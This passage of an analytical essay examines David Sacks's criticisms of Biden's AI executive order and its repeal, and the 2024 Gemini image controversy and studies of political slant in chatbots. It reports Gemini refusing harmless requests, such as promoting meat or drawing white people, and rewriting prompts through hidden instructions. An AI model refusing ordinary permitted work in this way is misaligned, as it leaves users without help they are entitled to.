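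Sacks was also wrong to say that 29 agencies would be issuing regulations. The council had 28 named members and a chair, its job was to coordinate, and several members, such as the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, do not regulate industry. The order only encouraged independent regulators such as the Federal Trade Commission and the Federal Communications Commission to consider acting, though Sacks said it directed the first and required the second to act.

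His worry about overlap was still reasonable. In JD Supra's *AI innovation or AI regulation?*, a lawyer discussing the order saw a real risk that six to twelve agencies would issue overlapping guidance. Some of that guidance could have become binding. The order required agencies to take steps towards making safety guidelines mandatory for critical infrastructure, such as power and water. It also asked for recommendations on regulating or overseeing models that might help someone make chemical, biological or nuclear weapons. Sacks was inaccurate about what the order already did, but he was right that its drafters expected more rules to follow.

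### Open-source models

The order did not restrict open-source models. It said that publishing a model's weights could bring substantial benefits to innovation but also substantial security risks, such as the removal of safeguards, and gave the Commerce Department 270 days to consult the public and report to the president. Narayanan, Kapoor and Bommasani called this "good news on paper" in *What the executive order means for openness in AI*. All three favour openness, and they pointed out that the order contained no licensing requirement, the policy open-source developers feared most.

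The consultation led the Commerce Department to advise against restricting open models at that stage, though Sacks could reply that restrictions begin with consultations. The department's report, published in July 2024, recommended watching for evidence of danger. That month Meta released Llama 3.1, whose largest version took about 3.8 × 10²⁵ operations to train, well under half the reporting threshold.

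Sacks also offered little evidence that lobbyists for closed models had shaped the order. Palihapitiya's account shows that well-known people had access, but he also thought many of them were trying to do the right thing. Sinofsky said he had "no idea" where the computing threshold came from, and only guessed that it came from the companies testifying to Congress. The order also called for action against dominant firms that used their control of chips, data or computing power to hold back competitors. A president can easily include such language, but it would be odd for those firms to have lobbied for it.

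### The case for the order

Supporters saw the threshold as a way to keep regulation light. In *Reactions to the Executive Order*, thezvi's collection of responses from the time, the economist Samuel Hammond argued that nobody can reliably predict what a general-purpose model will be able to do. A law against particular uses could therefore miss dangerous abilities that appeared unexpectedly. A computing threshold would apply only to the handful of companies at the frontier. Hammond added that no company had yet trained a model large enough to exceed it.

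Vivek Chilukuri, a foreign policy specialist, thought the order helped the United States lead by example. Other governments had moved ahead on AI policy, and Britain was holding an international summit on AI safety that week. He also warned that federal agencies had too few AI experts to carry out the order well.

thezvi answered the argument for regulating only outcomes, which Friedberg was far from alone in making. Once anybody can download a capable model, people will use it for everything it can do, and a government that wanted to police every use would have to watch what everyone typed into it. Monitoring a few enormous training runs is less intrusive. That seems right for catastrophic abilities, though not for fraud, which was Friedberg's example.

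The critics' best argument was about the order's later effects. Andrew Ng, a leading AI researcher and entrepreneur, accepted that the order was not currently stifling start-ups or open source. But he thought it was a step in that direction, because computing gets cheaper and reporting duties tend to grow. The order let the Commerce Department update the reporting threshold, so officials could adjust for cheaper computing if they chose to. Adam Thierer, a libertarian policy analyst, expected agencies to turn voluntary guidelines gradually into a "back-door regulatory regime". Chilson (2024), in *Chilson Testimony*, told a House committee the following March that the order would probably burden software development generally, which is close to what Sacks had said.

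### Eight reasons for leaving the Democrats

Friedberg then said that several lifelong Democrats he knew in Silicon Valley had changed their minds in recent weeks, and one of the hosts asked Sacks whether his Republican niche was growing. Sacks thought it was and had listed eight causes, but he described the shift as a move from the left to the centre.

Sacks listed eight causes. The first three were reckless spending and monetary policy in Washington; crime, drugs and homelessness in San Francisco; and COVID policies, which he said had harmed children's education and left employees feeling entitled to work from home. The next three were regulatory capture in Washington and Sacramento, the betrayal of liberal values such as free speech, and left-wing politicians' harassment of Musk and other "tech visionaries." The last two were "wokeness" and the war between Israel and Hamas, which had begun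 four weeks earlier, along with the support he saw for Hamas on the left.

AI came up only under the fourth heading, as an example that the hosts had just discussed, even though Biden had signed the order only four days earlier. The list is Sacks's own impression of why other people were moving, not a survey, but it suggests that he did not yet think of AI rules as a political cause in their own right. His endorsement of Trump the following June did not mention AI either. In July 2024, Semafor's *How Trump won, and Biden lost, part of Silicon Valley* (2024) named Sacks among Trump's prominent technology donors and singled out AI regulation as a policy that their support might affect.

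### Repeal

The Republican platform of July 2024 promised to repeal the order on the grounds that it hindered innovation and imposed left-wing ideas on the technology. Trump revoked it on 20 January 2025, his first day back in office, as Counsel Stack's *15 U.S.C. Chapter 119* records. Days later, a new order, in Federal Register (2025), directed three White House officials to review everything agencies had done under Biden's. One was the Special Advisor for AI and Crypto, Sacks's formal title.

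Biden's order lasted less than fifteen months. In that time, the Commerce Department proposed detailed rules on cloud customers and on regular reports from developers, but finished neither. Agencies did not have time to issue the conflicting regulations that Sacks expected, nor companies to beg for relief from them, so his forecast was never tested. The outcome he predicted was not the only possible one, since companies tired of overlapping rules can also ask for fewer of them. Altman had asked for a single agency five months before the order was issued.

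Something a little like the forecast happened later with state laws. In December 2025, Trump signed an order against state regulation of AI and said that developers needed a central source of approval, according to *A Critical Look at Trump's AI Executive Order* (Hendrix, 2025). Michigan Public called the order a major victory for Sacks.

Sacks remained hostile to federal oversight after leaving the White House. In May 2026 he called Trump to argue against a new AI order and got the signing called off, according to Fortune's *Tech billionaires convince Trump to back off AI executive order* (2026). Trump signed an order on 2 June anyway, but it did not authorise mandatory licensing or approval of AI models, according to NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights' *Trump Drew the Right Map for AI Oversight* (2026). In *Trump Signs Executive Order For AI Testing*, Representative Lori Trahan,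 a Democrat, complained that no federal agency had clear authority to step in when something went wrong with AI.

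## Google's Gemini and the charge of "woke AI"

Critics use "woke AI" to describe systems that they say favour progressive politics over accuracy. Sacks had been accusing institutions of enforcing left-wing opinion for thirty years before the term came into use. At Stanford he edited *The Stanford Review*, a conservative student newspaper that Thiel had co-founded in 1987, and that work led to their book *The Diversity Myth*. Stanford had replaced a required course on Western culture with a broader one and adopted a speech code. Sacks and Thiel argued that the university brought together students of different races and sexes but pressed them all towards the same opinions, and punished dissent in the name of tolerance.

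They had a point about the speech code, which a California court struck down in 1995. But Gerhard Casper, Stanford's president, and Condoleezza Rice, then its provost, called their account of the curriculum "a cartoon". The most damaging criticism came later, over passages about rape, one of which suggested that an accusation might reflect only "belated regret". Both men apologised in October 2016. Sacks called the book college journalism and said some of his former views embarrassed him, but neither man withdrew its main argument.

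### Trust and safety as censorship

Sacks later made much the same argument about social media. When Twitter, Facebook and other companies removed Trump in January 2021, Sacks objected that a few private firms now controlled the modern town square, even though he thought Trump had disqualified himself from office. In an essay that July, he warned that payment companies, including PayPal, would start cutting off customers for their opinions. He advised Musk during the takeover of Twitter in late 2022. Musk then gave journalists internal messages about the company's decisions on what to suppress.

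The charge was that trust and safety teams used safety as a cover for political censorship. The best evidence was Twitter's decision in October 2020 to block links to the newspaper story about Hunter Biden's laptop, which the company's chief executive soon called wrong. But such teams spend much of their time on spam, fraud and child abuse, and in April 2023 Sacks himself was willing to rely on them to combat AI misuse.

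By then, Sacks had already extended the complaint to AI. In February 2023 he objected on *All-In* that OpenAI had put a trust and safety filter between ChatGPT and the public, which let the company shape what people learned. Around the same time, Musk complained that ChatGPT would write a flattering poem about Biden but not about Trump. Sacks still shared that concern in May 2026, according to Benzinga's *David Sacks Backs Elon Musk On AI Bias, Warns Systems Could 'Lie'*.

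### What Gemini produced

Google enabled its Gemini chatbot to make pictures of people at the start of February 2024. Within three weeks, users were posting plainly wrong results. VentureBeat reported that requests for Nazi soldiers and American Founding Fathers produced racially diverse groups, and other users got Black Vikings. Gemini also appeared to refuse requests for pictures of white people. Google paused all images of people on Thursday 22 February, according to Fox Business' *Google admits its Gemini AI 'got it wrong'*, and apologised the next day.

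Some of Gemini's written answers were odd too. Stratechery, a newsletter by the technology analyst Ben Thompson, listed examples in which Gemini would not help promote meat or write a brief about fossil fuels, and responded that it was hard to say whether Hitler or the repeal of net neutrality had done more harm. (Net neutrality is the rule that internet providers must treat all traffic alike.) These answers are more relevant to the charge of political bias than the pictures are, because pictures of Black Nazis don't serve any political side.

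Prabhakar Raghavan, a senior vice president at Google, explained the errors in *Gemini image generation got it wrong. We'll do better* (2024). He said the company had wanted the tool to suit users around the world, so that someone asking for a picture of football players would see people of more than one ethnicity. Engadget's *Google explains why Gemini's image generation feature overcorrected for diversity* quotes him as saying that the tuning meant to produce a range of people "failed to account for cases that should clearly not show a range". He said the model had also become far more cautious than Google intended and refused harmless requests. According to Gizmodo (2024), Raghavan denied that the company had wanted it to refuse pictures of any group.

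*Google's Culture of Fear*, an article on the site Pirate Wires that is openly hostile to the company, gives a more detailed account from unnamed Google employees who spoke to Solana. They said that when a user asked for a picture, Gemini passed the request to a smaller language model, which rewrote it. Google had trained this model on examples generated by a third model, which was given several pages of instructions about diversity. "Show me an auto mechanic" might become a list of requests for an Asian mechanic, a Black woman mechanic and a Native American mechanic. The rewritten text then went to Imagen 2, a separate image model, which checked it against safety rules and drew the pictures.

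This fits Raghavan's explanation well, because a program that adds ethnicities to every request will add them to a request for the Founding Fathers unless someone programs an exception.

### Episodes 167 and 168

The *All-In* hosts discussed the story the day after the pause, in episode 167. The show notes from All-In (2024) list about 28 minutes for "Google's AI disaster" and include the question of whether Google is "too woke to function".

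Sacks blamed what he called "the underlying ideology that this AI model has been trained with", according to a transcript on All-In Predictions (2025), a website that grades the hosts' forecasts. He did not expect Google to remove the bias. "No, they're going to make it more subtle," he said, according to the same site. He feared that the company would reduce the bias until critics found it harder to point out, and that users would then absorb it without noticing.

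All-In Predictions' *E167* (2025) credits the most specific remedies to the other hosts. Friedberg thought a general question-answering service could succeed only if users could adjust its values and filters. Palihapitiya wanted Google to spend tens of billions of dollars a year on licensed training data and become the company people trusted to tell the truth. Chatbots have since gained hundreds of millions of users without the adjustable values Friedberg thought necessary, though many now let people set the tone.

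According to Shortform's summary, Friedberg also pointed out that Google was moving from finding information to interpreting it. A search engine returns a page of links for readers to choose from, but a chatbot gives one answer, so someone at the company has to make editorial decisions about what it should contain.

The hosts also criticised Google's published AI principles. According to TubeGraph's summary, which does not identify the speaker, the complaint was that goals such as being "socially beneficial" were vague and political and let staff slip in their own preferences. The hosts wanted truth to come first. The principles reproduced in Google's *AI Principles Progress Update 2023* (2023) commit the company to making accurate information available, but only as part of being socially beneficial, so the hosts were right that truth did not come first.

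By episode 168, a week later, Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, had told staff that the responses were unacceptable. He promised "structural changes" and more testing before launches, Michigan Public (2024) reported. The hosts discussed for another 23 minutes whether Pichai should lose his job and how much power Google's AI safety staff had, according to the chapter times in Metacast's *E168* (2024).

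Their explanation was now more about the company than the model. NotesCast's *E168* (2024) describes an argument that influential diversity, equity and inclusion (DEI) staff could overrule the people in charge of products, and that engineers were afraid to object. Summify's *E168* adds that the proposed fix was to limit human resources to tasks such as payroll and benefits and send serious complaints to outside lawyers. Neither summary says how much of this came from Sacks. The argument is close to the one *The Diversity Myth* made about Stanford.

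### How a model acquires a slant

A language model first learns to predict text from an enormous collection of writing. If some kinds of people wrote more of that collection than others, the model will tend to reproduce their views and assumptions, even if no one intends it to. Image models learn in a similar way from captioned pictures, and without correction they often draw doctors as white men because so many of the doctors in those pictures are white men.

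Developers then train the model further on human ratings. Raters compare possible answers, and the developer adjusts the model to produce more of the kind the raters prefer. The raters' opinions can affect the result, as can the guidelines the company gives them. A rule against offensive answers may sound neutral, but it will lead to a political slant if the raters find one side's opinions more offensive than the other's.

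The last route is hidden instructions, which the company adds to a user's request or uses to rewrite it. They are the easiest to change because the company only has to edit text.

According to the employees, Gemini's pictures went wrong mainly because of hidden instructions that Google had added to counter a bias in the training data. Training had also built the same preferences into the rewriting model. Sacks was therefore wrong, or at least imprecise, to attribute the pictures to an ideology in the main model's training. His theory fits Gemini's written answers better, since human ratings and guidelines probably shaped them, but Google has not published enough to settle the question.

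Sacks later also blamed Biden's executive order. In the May 2026 interview that Benzinga covered, he said the order had promoted DEI values in AI models, and he cited Gemini's Black George Washington. The order is a poor explanation because its equity provisions did not tell companies what their chatbots should draw, and Google had already published its principles on unfair bias in 2018.

### Measuring the slant

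Political scientists Sean Westwood, Justin Grimmer and Andrew Hall tested the general charge in a 2025 study, *Measuring Perceived Slant in Large Language Models Through User Evaluations*. They put 30 political questions to 24 models and had about 10,000 Americans judge the answers, collecting some 180,000 judgements. On 18 of the questions, people saw nearly all the models as leaning left. Both Democrats and Republicans saw this lean, though Republicans thought it was larger. When the researchers told the models to be neutral, people found the answers less slanted.

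So Sacks was right that the typical model leaned left, at least to Americans. But Google's models were rated the least slanted, and the perceived slant of OpenAI's was about four times as large. These ratings came fifteen months after Sacks predicted that Google would merely hide the problem.

Sacks could answer that readers would not notice a well-hidden bias. He may be right, but then the forecast is almost impossible to disprove, because the public could not tell a bias that Google had hidden perfectly from one it had removed. The site All-In Predictions lists the forecast twice, in nearly the same words, and its automated verdicts are inconsistent, with "right" for one and "ambiguous" for the other.

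The study is also limited because it measures impressions. An accurate answer can seem slanted to someone who dislikes the facts, and an even-tempered answer can be false. Other methods give different results. Anthropic's test, which compares how a model handles matching requests from the left and the right, gave Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro 97% for even-handedness, while All-In Predictions cites 2025 research that found Gemini often further left than ChatGPT. Newer models have since replaced all those tested.

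### Poor testing or politics

Google's co-founder Sergey Brin told a gathering of AI developers in early March that the image failure was "mostly due to not thorough testing" (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2024, *Sergey Brin, who ‘kind of came out of retirement’*). He admitted that Gemini "leans left in many cases" but said this was unintentional and that Google did not know why. He thought thorough testing of rival chatbots, including Musk's Grok, would also turn up answers that seemed far left.

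The pictures support Brin's account over the idea of a deliberate plan, because a company trying to influence opinion quietly would be unlikely to choose them. They embarrassed Google, offended people across the political spectrum and preceded a fall of about $90 billion in the market value of its parent company.

But poor testing doesn't rule out politics as a cause. Testers look for the mistakes they are worried about, and a team worried about showing too few minorities may not think to check for too many. Solana's sources said the team had been warned about the problem before launch, which would mean it failed to act on a test. Former employees told The Free Press that engineers had to state the "DEI impact" of even tiny software fixes. These accounts come from unhappy staff and appeared in publications already critical of Google's politics, so they are better evidence that such a culture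 existed in parts of the company than that it dominated the whole company. The most likely explanation is an ordinary engineering mistake that the company's culture made more likely and harder to report.

### Whose idea of neutral

The hosts' demand for truth works well for the Founding Fathers, because there is a fact about what they looked like, but it doesn't settle how Gemini should depict Raghavan's football players. Gemini could match the players in one country, the players in the whole world, or the pictures it learned from, and none of these would be untrue. Google conceded in its principles that fair and unfair bias can be hard to tell apart and that the difference varies between cultures. Brin similarly said that people define misinformation according to their politics.

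This is a serious problem for anyone who wants to require neutrality, but it doesn't excuse every answer. People who disagree about abortion can still agree that a chatbot should be able to compare Hitler with a telecoms policy. They can also ask for consistency, so that a model that writes a poem about one president will write one about the other. Sacks's complaint is strongest where it relies on such a test.

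Another objection to enforcing neutrality is that an official who can punish a company for a slanted model can also decide what counts as slanted, and companies may avoid true statements that displease the party in power. In July 2024, in a case about social media laws in Texas and Florida, the Supreme Court said that a state may not interfere with private speech to impose its own idea of ideological balance. The court has not decided how far this protects a chatbot's answers. The government has more freedom as a customer, since any buyer may specify what it wants, but a very large customer can influence what a company sells to everybody else.

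Sacks ought to find this objection persuasive, because he had condemned officials for pressing social networks to remove posts. In May 2026 he still said the biggest danger was that government would use AI to "surveil us, control us, censor us". That concern applies equally to pressure from Republican and Democratic administrations.

### The power of the largest companies

Competition is another way to deal with slanted models, and it requires no official definition of neutrality. One of the hosts said in episode 167 that the Gemini failure was a chance for many models to spread and for open source to win. Users who disliked one company's answers could then use another model.

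Sacks had long wanted to limit the power of the largest technology companies. He thought antitrust regulators should stop them from using one dominant product to push rivals out of another market, for example by bundling the two. But he objected when the Biden administration's Federal Trade Commission tried to block acquisitions, because start-ups and their investors depend on being able to sell. His position was consistent, and it also served his business interests. Microsoft had bought Yammer, Craft needed buyers for its companies, and Glue had to compete with the chat software that Microsoft bundled with its office programs.

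Fortune (2025) reported that Trump's July 2025 order against "woke AI" aimed to keep ideological bias out of the language models the government uses. In a16z's *David Sacks* (2025), an interview posted that November, Sacks warned of an "Orwellian" AI that would distort information to suit the people in power.
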